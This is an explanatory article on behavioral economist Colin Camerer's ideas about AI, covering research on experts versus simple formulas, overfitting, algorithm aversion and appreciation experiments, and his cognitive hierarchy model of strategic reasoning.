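# Colin Camerer on how people perceive and respond to AI and algorithms

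## Camerer's statements on AI and the research on expert judgment behind them

Colin Camerer is a behavioral economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Behavioral economists study how limits on computation, willpower and self-interest shape people's choices. Camerer has studied these limits in games, financial markets and the brain, and his writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of his work. It goes back to his research as a graduate student on how well experts predict compared with a simple formula. An algorithm is any explicit rule that turns inputs into a prediction or decision, so a three-variable formula and a large AI model are both algorithms. Psychologists had been comparing people with algorithms for about 25 years before Camerer finished his doctorate.

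Camerer came to the University of Chicago in the late 1970s to study finance. In *Colin Camerer on Neuroeconomics*, a November 2024 Masters in Business interview, he recalls passing the preliminary examination in finance and then turning to two psychologists, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who studied how actual decisions depart from the mathematical ideal. They jointly advised his 1981 dissertation, *The Validity and Utility of Expert Judgment*. He took up game theory later, in his first post at Northwestern University. In the podcast episode *Colin Camerer on the Neuroscience of Economic Thinking*, Carroll (2026) credits him with more or less inventing behavioral game theory, the study of how people with ordinary limits play strategic games. As part of that work, he and two colleagues published the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004, in which players reason a limited number of steps and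 assume that others reason fewer. At Caltech he added neuroeconomics, which uses measurements such as brain scans and eye tracking to explain economic choices.

### Three ideas about AI

Camerer's main statement on AI began as a talk at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in September 2017. Camerer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, the published chapter, puts forward three ideas that he calls "highly speculative":

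- Machine learning, the fitting of a predictive rule to data, can find new variables that help to predict what people choose.
- Some common limits of human prediction resemble the errors of badly done machine learning.
- Firms and other institutions can use AI both to overcome human limits and to exploit them.

In the conference draft, *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics*, Camerer (2017) was less confident. He counted only two and a half ideas, because the third was short, and said he knew something about AI from teaching neural networks in the 1990s but was not an expert. In both versions he treats "AI" and "machine learning" as the same thing because all his examples concern prediction, though he grants that AI is broader. The examples are regressions, decision trees, neural networks that forecast moves in a game, and film recommendations, and they do not include systems that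 hold a conversation.

A bargaining experiment by Camerer, Gideon Nave and Alec Smith illustrates the first idea. Two players have ten seconds to divide a sum between one and six dollars, and only one of them knows how large it is. They bargain by moving cursors along a number line, and the computer records both positions every 25 milliseconds. Game theory uses only the size of the sum to predict how often the players will fail to agree. The cursor record adds many other variables, such as the distance between the two positions and the time since the last concession. Camerer reports that a rule fitted to the cursor data predicted disagreement about as well as the size of the sum did, and that a rule using both did substantially better, when tested on bargaining rounds the researchers had held back. The way people bargain therefore carries information that the theory leaves out. It is not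 yet known why, and Camerer presents the result as a starting point for theory. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists the finding first among the cases in which machine learning now predicts better than classic economic models.

The second idea takes up the longest stretch of the chapter and connects with the dissertation. In this part, Camerer says people resist formulas because they dislike throwing information away. Researchers call the preference for a human judge over a better-performing algorithm "algorithm aversion", a phrase Camerer never uses in the chapter. His argument concerns any rule that ignores most of what a person can see, whether a machine or a clerk applies it.

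### What he has said since

Camerer has since written about AI mainly with others, and mainly as a tool and subject of research. He co-wrote a survey with Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*. They want behavioral scientists to assess how AI systems behave, use them in research, and study what happens when people and AI interact. They define AI far more broadly than Camerer did in 2019, covering everything from clocks to language models. One of their points bears on his older theme. They think it may be much easier to remove bias from an AI system than from everyday human judgment, since developers can reweight data and retrain a model. Because the survey has nineteen authors, no single sentence in it is safe evidence of Camerer's own opinion.

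The position paper by Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, opens with the prediction that "AI will transform social sciences." They want researchers to use AI agents as partners for human subjects in experiments, as stand-ins for human subjects, and as assistants that code and summarize data. They answer critics who call simulated subjects unreliable by pointing to how quickly developers have fixed earlier flaws, and they describe the critics' list of faults as a to-do list. But they warn that AI agents often behave differently from people. They cite *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), an experiment in which language models traded an asset at close to its underlying value, whereas human traders usually produce a price bubble. They also briefly discuss how people treat AI partners, noting that people dislike bargaining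 with them.

Two long interviews add very little to the 2019 chapter and the research behind it on whether people trust AI or should, since Camerer doesn't discuss the question in either. In Masters in Business, he describes a patent he shares on an algorithm that picks each question based on the previous answers, to find out quickly how much risk a person likes. He also says machine learning could be used on film or written statements to judge whether someone talks like a person on the autism spectrum. In *Colin Camerer*, an episode of the Stanford research center podcast Human Centered, he calls an algorithm that predicts where people will look in a picture "extremely accurate" and names AI as a crowded field for young economists.

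### Overfitting and sparsity

Camerer retells the older research in the vocabulary of machine learning, relying mainly on four terms. A feature is one input variable that a predictive rule may use. Suppose a graduate school wants to predict which students will finish, grades predict the outcome correctly for 80 percent of students, and nothing else on the application form is informative. The school looks at ten past students. A rule that students with high grades finish and students with low grades leave is right about eight of them. It is wrong about a philosophy student with high grades who left, and about a student who had low grades and a letter from a famous professor, and who finished. Adding exceptions for philosophers with high grades and for weak students with famous referees makes the rule right about all ten.

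Then 100 new students arrive, 20 of whom fit one of the exceptions. The plain rule predicts 80 of the 100 correctly. The improved rule makes the same predictions for the 80 students who fit no exception, and gets 64 right. For the other 20, it reverses the plain rule's predictions, 16 of which were right, so it gets only 4 right. Its accuracy drops from 100 percent on the old cases to 68 percent on the new ones. This is called overfitting, which means that the rule has captured accidents of the old cases. Machine learning researchers call the old cases the training set and the new ones the test set, and they judge a rule by its accuracy on the test set.

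Their usual protection is regularization, which means penalizing complexity while fitting the rule. In the method known as LASSO, the computer chooses the weights *w* on the features so as to minimize

squared prediction errors + λ × (sum of the absolute values of *w*),

where λ sets the severity of the penalty. A feature keeps its weight only if it reduces the errors by more than the weight costs. Many features end up with a weight of exactly zero. The resulting rule has sparsity: it uses few features and ignores the rest.

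A simple rule can predict almost as well as a complex one. Camerer cites a study by Alexander Peysakhovich and Jeffrey Naecker, who asked 315 people online how much they would pay for various gambles. They fitted regularized regressions with 175 variables to 70 percent of the answers and tested them on the remaining 30 percent. Prospect theory, a psychological model of risky choice, predicted the test answers almost exactly as well with only two parameters. Camerer limits the conclusion to this kind of choice. The bargaining experiment supports that limit, because the additional variables did improve predictions there.

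### Clinicians against formulas

Camerer traces the comparison of experts with formulas to a short book published in 1954 by Paul Meehl, a practicing clinician with an interest in statistics. Meehl collected all the studies he could find, 22 in total, that compared clinicians' judgments and the predictions of a simple linear model with what actually happened. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Meehl meant the models as a minimum standard that an experienced clinician should exceed. Twenty years later, the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan wrote that "the floor turned out to be a ceiling," because the model had matched or beaten the average clinician in all 22 studies.

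William Grove and colleagues reviewed a larger collection of 117 studies in 2000. By Camerer's account, they found only six, about 5 percent, in which clinicians were more accurate on average. The other 111 include ties, so they were not all wins for the formula, but a tie still matters when a formula costs almost nothing to apply. Averages might also hide a few outstanding individuals. Lewis Goldberg and others looked for them in later studies and found that only a minority of clinicians were more accurate than the models.

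Researchers then looked at where the clinicians went wrong. They found that clinicians were good at measuring things about a patient and at suggesting what to measure, but weak at combining the measurements in the same way each time. Meehl was not surprised. He wrote in 1986 that at a supermarket checkout the clerk adds up the prices, and nobody estimates the bill by looking at the heap of groceries. On this reading, experts may still have to choose what to measure and supply some of the values, so a formula does not replace expertise altogether.

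Estimating good weights, however, requires many past cases with known outcomes, and few organizations had them. Dawes proposed in 1979 not to estimate weights at all. Instead, he standardized each feature, so that it measures how far a case lies above or below the average, and then added the features up. Equal weights often predict almost as well as the statistically best ones, and Camerer cites his advisers, Einhorn and Hogarth, for this result. Dawes's most extreme example predicts marital happiness from the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. The correlation with happiness was .40 in one study and .81 in another, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

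His better-known example concerns admissions to the doctoral program in psychology at the University of Oregon between 1964 and 1967. Dawes standardized each student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grade average and quality of undergraduate college, and gave the three equal weight. In 1969 he compared the result with faculty ratings of how well the students had done.

| Predictor | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
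|---|---|
| Three-variable formula, equal weights | .48 |
| Statistical model of the committee's own ratings | .25 |
| Admissions committee's ratings | .19 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for. The formula accounts for only about 23 percent, but that is still far more than the committee, which accounts for less than 4 percent.

Camerer concedes that selection makes Dawes's analysis "much less than ideal". Dawes could use only the 111 students whom the committee had admitted and who had stayed enrolled. Since the committee had picked the people it rated highly, its ratings of those students probably varied little, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. This probably hurts the committee more than the formula, so the true gap may be smaller. Camerer also names a flaw that would make the committee look more accurate: some of the faculty members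 who rated the students in 1969 had probably also rated them as applicants, and people tend to stand by their earlier opinions. The Oregon figures alone cannot show how much a formula improves on a committee, and the case for formulas depends far more on the many studies that Meehl and Grove assembled.

### Replacing judges with a model of themselves

The middle row of the table is the oddest of the three results, because its model was built without data on which students succeeded. Dawes called the technique "bootstrapping" (statisticians use the word for something else). The researcher runs a regression that predicts a judge's past judgments, not the outcomes, from the features of each case. The regression yields the weights that the judge seems to apply, and the researcher then uses those weights in place of the judge.

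A copy can be more accurate than the original because a judge is inconsistent. One can split each judgment into two parts:

judgment = weighted sum of the features + residual.

The residual is whatever the weights do not explain, such as fatigue, mood or the effect of the previous file, but also any real insight into the particular case. If it is pure noise, unrelated to the outcome, then

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of the model × correlation between judge and model.

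The last factor is below 1 for anyone who is not perfectly consistent, so the judge must do worse than the model. The Oregon numbers fit this pattern if the committee's ratings correlated at about .76 with the model of them, since .25 × .76 is .19. Bootstrapping therefore corrects only inconsistency. If the committee gave the wrong weights to grades and test scores, the model of the committee applies the same wrong weights to every application. This helps explain why the model did so much worse than the formula with equal weights.

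In a 1981 article, Camerer examined the general conditions under which bootstrapping succeeds and reported that it typically improves accuracy. In his dissertation, he asked whether the residual is just noise. A judge who sees the same case twice will repeat an insight but not a passing mood, so one can estimate the noise from how far the two judgments differ. In the few studies that had reported the necessary figures, only about 40 percent of the variance in the residual was noise, which meant that judges were also reacting consistently to something the regression had missed.

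A stable reaction may still be a prejudice, and Camerer points out that this part of the residual could be unrelated to outcomes. In at least one setting, though, the residual was related to outcomes. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied managers who forecast product sales and the rate at which customers redeem coupons. In their 1990 paper, the managers' residuals correlated at about .30 with actual outcomes, and the average of the managers' forecast and the model's was substantially more accurate than the model alone.

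## Why people resist algorithms, and when they prefer them

Blattberg and Hoch's result favors combining a manager's forecast with a model's, but academics may refuse to compute a model's forecast at all. In his 2019 chapter, Camerer recalls that he never persuaded a graduate admissions committee, at the University of Pennsylvania or at Caltech, to compute statistical ratings of applicants. Despite Dawes's figures from Oregon, the committees would not use ratings even to screen out people they were nearly certain to reject.

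### The distaste for throwing information away

His explanation is that "the human mind rebels against regularization and the resulting sparsity." Someone reading an application has a transcript, an essay and several letters, but a three-variable formula requires ignoring a letter that calls the applicant the best student in ten years. The letter may be right, and the reader can easily imagine a brilliant student whom the formula would miss. The harm from relying on letters is much harder to see because it is spread over hundreds of applicants as slightly worse predictions. Camerer thinks people most dislike ignoring information when it is already in front of them, and that ignoring letters of recommendation takes willpower or arrogance.

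This would help explain why clinicians reacted to Meehl's findings with disbelief in the 1950s. Camerer also finds the dislike ironic, since the brain filters out most of what the senses deliver, and does so very efficiently in vision. People object only when they have to discard something knowingly. He gives "illusory correlation" as a second cause. Someone who already believes that letters predict success will notice and remember the cases that fit, so experience does not correct the belief.

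Camerer's main example is the short, unstructured job interview. He cites a large body of research showing that whatever such interviews by untrained people predict about later performance, numbers predict better. Economics departments used to interview new PhDs in hotel suites at the profession's annual meeting, and Camerer took part. Interviewers say they are probing how deeply a candidate understands the topic, but he suspects they are really asking, "Do they belong in my tribe?" He calls such interviews a waste of time, though he grants that a department may also use them to attract a candidate. If they do contain useful information, he would record them, add a task closer to the job, such as reviewing a difficult paper, and let machine learning, rather than an untrained interviewer, determine what predicts tenure.

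He takes another example from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who distinguished two ways to forecast how a project will turn out. Someone planning to write a book takes the inside view when they think about the outline, the difficult chapters and the free months ahead. At its extreme, this means treating every case as unique. To take the outside view, they would look at how long similar books took other people. They would then ignore nearly everything particular to their own book, or in Camerer's terms, set the weight of those features to zero.

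Much of this evidence is anecdotal. The story about the committees is Camerer's own recollection, and he doesn't report how many committees he approached or what reasons they gave. The research on interviews shows that they predict badly, but not why people like them, and wanting to hire members of one's own tribe is a different motive from disliking sparsity. The inside and outside views restate the same idea. Camerer cites a 1986 article by his adviser Einhorn for the claim that people dislike discarding information, but the chapter contains no experiment that tests this claim. The explanation is plausible, but a committee might refuse a formula for several other reasons, and psychologists have tested some of those directly.

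### Errors that people can see

People also resist algorithms because they forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done, using eight facts about each. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, a second made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base a bonus of up to $10 on the model's forecasts or their own.

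People who had seen the model perform chose it less often. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not seen it. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, barely changed people's confidence in their own forecasts. The researchers repeated the experiment with 410 people and then with 1,036, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The human forecasts had nearly twice the error of the model's, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. The same happened when 354 people chose between the model and another participant, rather than themselves. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and for 83 percent of them the model had been more accurate. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in the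 smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

Dietvorst and colleagues also tested an idea they attribute to the same Einhorn article, that people reject formulas because a formula is bound to err, while a human judge might be perfect. The data did not support this. In every group they asked, participants thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction.

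The experiments show that algorithm aversion can arise even when the model isn't sparse. The model used every fact the participants had, and the researchers told them so, which left no grounds for the objection Camerer describes. But intolerance of visible errors doesn't explain his committees' resistance well, because they had refused to compute the ratings at all and so had never seen a formula make mistakes about their own applicants.

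### Control and special human knowledge

A committee that adopts a formula also gives up some of its power to decide. A draft of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2018 article *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports an experiment on this loss of control. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did.

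In a further experiment with 816 people, the researchers reduced how much people could change the model's forecasts. The share choosing the model was 47 percent with no changes allowed, 71 percent with changes of up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68 percent with changes of up to 2. People who could adjust by 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. They seem to value having some say for its own sake. A wish to add information the model neglected is a hard explanation to support, because two percentiles are trivial next to an average error of 17.5, and someone who had spotted something important in a student's record would need to change the forecast by far more.

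The wish for control may not be specific to algorithms. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) describes work by Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants relied too little on both human and AI agents, even when the agents clearly outperformed them. In a related experiment, people relied more on AI when they were given information about performance, but they rarely lost the desire for personal control.

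*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), a review by two legal scholars, argues that people also resist algorithms because they believe some experts know things an algorithm cannot, and because they have moral or emotional objections to being judged by one. Its list of twelve sources of aversion includes one close to Camerer's, the worry that an algorithm leaves out something relevant, such as how well an employee would fit into a team after a promotion. Camerer goes further. He thinks people resist dropping information even when it does not help to predict.

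The 2015 experiments contain some evidence on special knowledge. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare people with the model on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the person is much better). In the two business school studies that included these questions, participants rated themselves or another participant as better than the model at finding underappreciated candidates (3.74 and 4.04) and at detecting exceptions (3.55 and 3.91). They rated the model as better at weighing information consistently (2.33 and 2.05). When the task was to rank states, participants no longer rated people as better at detecting exceptions. People seem to credit human judges with insight into other people, and an admissions committee might refuse a formula for this reason.

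Moral objections are harder to weigh. Sunstein and Gaffe give bail and medical treatment as examples. These objections need not rest on a mistake about accuracy, since a defendant may want a human judge while accepting that an algorithm predicts better. But Irlenbusch reports two experiments by Hüholt and Szech (2026), with real donations at stake, in which participants delegated moral choices more often to an AI than to another person, probably because they could pass on some of the responsibility.

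### When people prefer the algorithm

All these explanations assume that people do resist algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite in several tasks. They asked participants for an estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise. The measure was

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate),

so that 0 percent means ignoring the advice and 100 percent means adopting it. Everyone working on the same question received the same number, and only the stated source differed.

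| Task | Participants | Weight when advice came from people | Weight when it came from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict whether one stranger will like another | 286 | 26% | 38% |

Researchers call this algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Specialists expected the opposite when Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking task. On average, they thought people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight. When students could choose their adviser for the photograph task, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant.

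The difference from the 2015 results is smaller than it looks, because participants in those experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human forecaster. Logg and colleagues also point out that many studies ask people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. People give too little weight to almost any advice, typically moving only about a third of the way toward another person's estimate, so those who refuse to follow an algorithm may simply be overconfident in their own judgment. When the researchers had 403 people choose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or another participant's, people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

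Algorithm appreciation is weakest when people are experts and the algorithm competes with their own judgment, as was the case for Camerer's committees. A committee could have refused the formula because it was confident in its own expertise, even if it had no particular feelings about sparsity.

### Underuse and overreliance in 2026

By 2026, economists had largely stopped asking whether people like or dislike algorithms in general. Irlenbusch reviews experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people both underuse good systems and rely too much on bad ones. Irlenbusch judges behavior by "calibrated reliance", which means using a system when it improves a decision and not using it when it doesn't. The review is selective, and it treats the experiments as evidence of why people rely on AI in a given setting, without claiming that the average effects hold everywhere.

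Overconfidence can also lead managers to underuse algorithms in hiring. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2026) found that managers often failed to hand decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability to recruit. They delegated more after feedback on their own errors, but explaining how the algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make it more acceptable to them. People sometimes react to the source alone. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human music until they learned that AI had made it, and then would pay much less for it.

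There is equally direct evidence that people rely too much on algorithms. Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that participants were more likely to follow deficient advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information available to them, although Camerer says people hate to disregard such information.

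A general preference for using all available information cannot explain both patterns. Camerer's explanation covers, at most, cases where a person has a full file and can see that the rule uses only a small part of it. Such cases were normal when Dawes and Meehl wrote but have become less common. A large language model can read the whole application, including the letters, so anyone who objects only to discarded information has no reason to resist it. If Camerer is right, people should accept such a system more easily than a three-variable formula, even where the formula predicts better.

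### Simple rules against complex ones

A direct test of Camerer's explanation would hold accuracy fixed and vary how many inputs the algorithm uses. All participants would see twenty facts about each applicant and receive identical advice, along with the same figure for the algorithm's past accuracy. Half would be told that the algorithm uses three of the facts, and the other half that it uses all twenty. If Camerer is right, the first group will give the advice less weight, and the difference will shrink when the experimenter hides the seventeen unused facts. Visible errors and loss of control could not explain the difference, because they are the same for both groups. Belief in special human knowledge could explain it if participants think they can learn something from the unused facts. The experimenter could check this by showing some participants that those facts do not improve predictions.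 A final group could get the advice from a person who follows a three-item checklist, and participants should dislike that person as much as the three-fact algorithm.

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) at the University of Cologne asked 509 people online to forecast demand for ten products. For each product, participants saw a chart of demand over the past ten periods, made a forecast, received advice from an algorithm and could then revise. One group learned nothing about the algorithm. A second learned that it averaged the ten past figures, and a third received an explanation of a neural network trained on similar data. All three groups received the same advice. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, so the average was the best available forecast.

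| What participants learned | Weight on advice | Understanding (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the algorithm | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 units |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 units |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 units |

People understood the average best but used it least, which made them less accurate. The advice was off by only 66 units on average, so all three groups would have done better to follow it completely. Participants also rated whether the rule was too simple or too complex for the task. The more they thought it too simple, the less weight they gave its advice, but those who thought it too complex did not give it less weight. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) describe this pattern as a plateau in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, the published version. The same team had already found in *Keep It Mystic?*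 that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting rule helped people understand it but made them use its advice less.

These results support part of what Camerer says, that people rate a simple rule lower than a complicated one even when the two are equally accurate. Logg and colleagues, who found a preference for algorithms, did not tell participants that the "algorithm" was a plain average of other people's estimates. The results here suggest that participants might have given it less weight had they known.

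But the Cologne experiment varied complexity, not the number of inputs. Both rules used all ten past figures, and the average gives each equal weight. The average does ignore their order, so participants who saw a trend in the chart may have felt that it discarded the trend, as Camerer would expect. Haubitz and colleagues instead suggest that people expect an algorithm to be sophisticated and are disappointed by an average. A neural network that used only three of twenty facts would test the two explanations against each other. People should accept its advice if they want sophistication, but still resist it if they hate to discard information.

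## Human judgment as bad machine learning, and machines that imitate human limits

Camerer thinks that when people reject a simple rule, the rules they make up instead are too complicated. "We are born to overfit," he writes in the 2019 chapter. He stated the idea without qualification in the slides for his 2017 talk, *AI and behavioral economics*, under the heading "Human judgment overfits", but in the chapter he presents it as a hypothesis about some everyday judgments. He uses it to explain why people are overconfident and learn so little from their mistakes.

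### Overconfidence as a failure to expect overfitting

Camerer defines overconfidence as putting too narrow a range around a prediction. An admissions officer might be nearly certain that a student's grade average will fall between 3.6 and 3.8, when it could easily be 3.0. Camerer attributes this to overfitting. If people don't discard weak features, the rule in their heads will fit the cases they have already seen very well. They take this fit as a sign of how well they will predict new cases, so they don't expect their accuracy to drop.

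The hypothesis therefore has two parts, that people overfit and that they don't allow for it. People who knew they were overfitting would still predict badly, but they wouldn't be overconfident.

Camerer's main evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Eight experienced clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real person in four stages. The first stage was three sentences on the person's background, education and occupation. The next three covered childhood, schooling, and the army and the years after it, in up to two pages each. After every stage, the participants answered 25 five-choice questions about the person's personality, so guessing would get 20 percent right.

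| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three sentences | 26% | 33% | 7 points |
| After all the material | 28% | 53% | 25 points |

After reading the extra pages, people answered an average of half a question more correctly out of 25, a gain that could be due to chance. They thought they had answered five more correctly. The clinicians were no more accurate than the students.

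Camerer compares the growing gap between confidence and accuracy to the gap between a rule's accuracy on old and new cases, which also widens as the rule uses more features. The comparison is loose, because Oskamp's participants judged a single person and had no old cases to fit a rule to. At most, they could fit a story to the facts about that person. Severe overfitting should also lower accuracy, but theirs stayed flat, just above chance. A simpler explanation is that people judge how much they know by how much they have read.

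In a footnote, Camerer cites Goldberg's 1959 finding that experience did little to improve clinicians' accuracy but tended to reduce their overconfidence. If that is right, people can learn to expect the drop without getting better at predicting. In the five studies in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, which compared people with chatbots, participants estimated after each task how well they had done. People were overconfident in three of the studies and underconfident in the other two. An explanation based on overfitting would have to account for the underconfidence as well.

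### Adding exceptions instead of correcting errors

Camerer illustrates the failure to learn from mistakes with an admissions director who believes that students who play an instrument have good study habits. The director admits the drummer of a punk band, who struggles and drops out. A neural network would use the error to reduce the weight on "plays music". The director can instead split the feature into "plays drums" and "plays another instrument", and keep believing that students who play other instruments have good study habits. The new feature explains one past case perfectly but may well mislead on the next, like the exception for philosophy students in the graduate school example.

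Another director might blame punk rather than drums. Suppose a jazz drummer and a punk guitarist apply. The director who distrusts drummers rejects the drummer and admits the guitarist, and the director who distrusts punk does the opposite. Both feel they have learned from experience, but they disagree about both applicants, so one of them must be wrong about each. Camerer points out that such disagreement limits how accurate judges can be on average. The example is invented, and he gives no data on how often real admissions officers reason this way.

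### The test Camerer proposed

Camerer suggests testing this by collecting people's predictions, fitting an algorithm to the same cases, and then deliberately fitting it badly, for example by leaving out the correction for overfitting. If he is right, the impaired algorithm should make errors like people's. To apply this to Oskamp's experiment, researchers would need many files with known answers and would give the algorithm more of each file at each stage. Its accuracy on the files it was fitted to should rise as people's confidence did, while its accuracy on new files stays flat. Researchers should also compare errors question by question, since two judges can both score 28 percent and get different questions wrong.

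Nobody appears to have published this test. The nearest experiment has a result Camerer would not expect. In *Man [and Woman] vs. Machine*, 11 students in a language processing course each wrote between 16 and 61 rules for finding simple noun phrases in English text, working from a sample of 25,000 words. Their rules did almost as well on new text as on the sample, and the study concludes that people "seem immune to overtraining". The three best students came close to a machine learning system trained on the same sample. But grammar is regular, and the students could check every rule against thousands of examples. An admissions director sees a few dozen students a year and waits years to learn how they did, which makes it much easier to mistake a coincidence for a pattern.

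Two reviews draw parallels between people and machines without testing them directly. *Training Humans and Machines* (2018) compares overfitting to the last stage of learning a skill, when the skill has become automatic and no longer adapts well to new situations. Varied practice helps with both problems. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) notes that people are most overconfident when evidence is striking but thin. Similarly, some algorithms select a very specific rule that was always right in a handful of cases over a general rule that was usually right in many. The review adds that people probably do this "for different reasons".

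### Noise and limited resources

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar objection at the 2017 conference. In his published remarks, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he accepts that one can model some human overconfidence as Camerer does. But he thinks the processes in human judgment are "quite different" from those that make software overconfident, though he doesn't describe the difference. He also says that most human error is better seen as random noise than as bias, since people shown the same thing twice often respond differently.

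Overfitting, unlike noise, should lead a judge to repeat the same error on the same file. Camerer's dissertation found both noise and stable reactions in judges' ratings, so some of the stable reactions could reflect mistaken rules. Overfitting and noise are easy to confuse in a committee, because members who each apply their own exceptions consistently will look noisy as a group.

Noise can also produce overconfidence if people don't notice it. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* reports an experiment in which 20 participants combined visual signals and said how confident they were. Average confidence fell when the signals were faint. Signals that varied widely were also harder to combine, but they did not reliably lower confidence, and participants then overestimated how often they were right. The same blindness could explain Oskamp's result, because longer files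 give people more information to combine and more chances to make errors they don't notice.

A more forgiving view is that many mistakes are sensible uses of limited resources. Camerer raised it in the 2024 Masters in Business interview, when the host, Ritholtz, asked what students should learn. He recommended cognitive science, where researchers study "resource rationality". His example is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Someone who adjusts step by step from that number has to stop somewhere, and stopping early may be rational when memory or time is short. He said economists would ask what the constraint is and whether an experiment can test it. Without such a test, one could excuse any mistake by inventing a constraint to fit it.

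Camerer did not connect this view with his 2019 hypothesis, and the two are hard to combine. A judge who wanted to save effort should welcome a three-variable formula, because it lets them ignore most of the file. Camerer's committees instead spent more effort and probably made worse predictions. More time should also reduce errors caused by haste, but someone who overfits may use it to find more exceptions.

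### Players who reason a few steps

Camerer's work on games describes limited reasoning much more precisely. In the Poisson version of the cognitive hierarchy model, the share of players who reason *k* steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Players at level 0 choose at random or pick whatever stands out. Everyone else assumes that all other players reason fewer steps than they do, and chooses the best response to that mixture.

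Suppose many people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If τ is 1.5, the model gives:

| Level | Share of players | Average they expect from others | Their guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |

A level 2 player thinks all the others are at level 0 or 1. These levels occur in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so the player expects 40 percent at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two-thirds of that is 26.7.

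Standard game theory predicts that everyone will choose zero, the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. In the hierarchy, the average guess is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3 and a player who chooses zero loses. Reasoning beyond level 3 changes the guess by less than two points, so players lose little by stopping there, as resource rationality would suggest.

Camerer compares the model with machine learning using results from Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang. They recorded how people played 200 games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which each player had three possible actions. The task was to predict which action a person would choose. As Liang explains in the later survey, one can score a model by its completeness:

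completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) ÷ (error of a naive guess − lowest possible error).

| Method | Error rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guess | .6667 | 0% |
| Game-theoretic equilibrium | .4722 | 51% |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | .3159 | 92% |
| Machine-learned rule | .2984 | 97% |
| Best possible | .2869 | 100% |

For the hierarchy, this is (.6667 − .3159) ÷ (.6667 − .2869) = .3508 ÷ .3798, or 92 percent. For the machine-learned rule, it is .3683 ÷ .3798, or 97 percent. (The table in Camerer's chapter has the end points reversed, with 1 for the naive guess and 0 for the best possible method.) Even the best possible method is wrong 29 percent of the time, because people facing the same game choose different actions and the method can predict only one.

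The machine-learned rules could draw on 88 features of each action. When Fudenberg and Liang applied the method to older laboratory games, the best decision tree with two branching points was level 1 reasoning, a rule behavioral economists already knew. Its error was 38.4 percent, and a tree with five branching points lowered this only to 36.5 percent.

The 92 percent score depends on an easy version of the task, in which only the model's most likely action counts as its prediction (*Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, 2019). *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) reports that when the model had to predict what share of people would choose each action, in 466 games, the hierarchy's completeness was only 43.6 percent. A model in which everyone reasons one step but makes random errors reached 72.7 percent, and adding the full hierarchy to those errors raised this only to 72.9 percent.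 People facing a new game seem to think one step ahead and make random errors, which gives some support to Kahneman's emphasis on noise.

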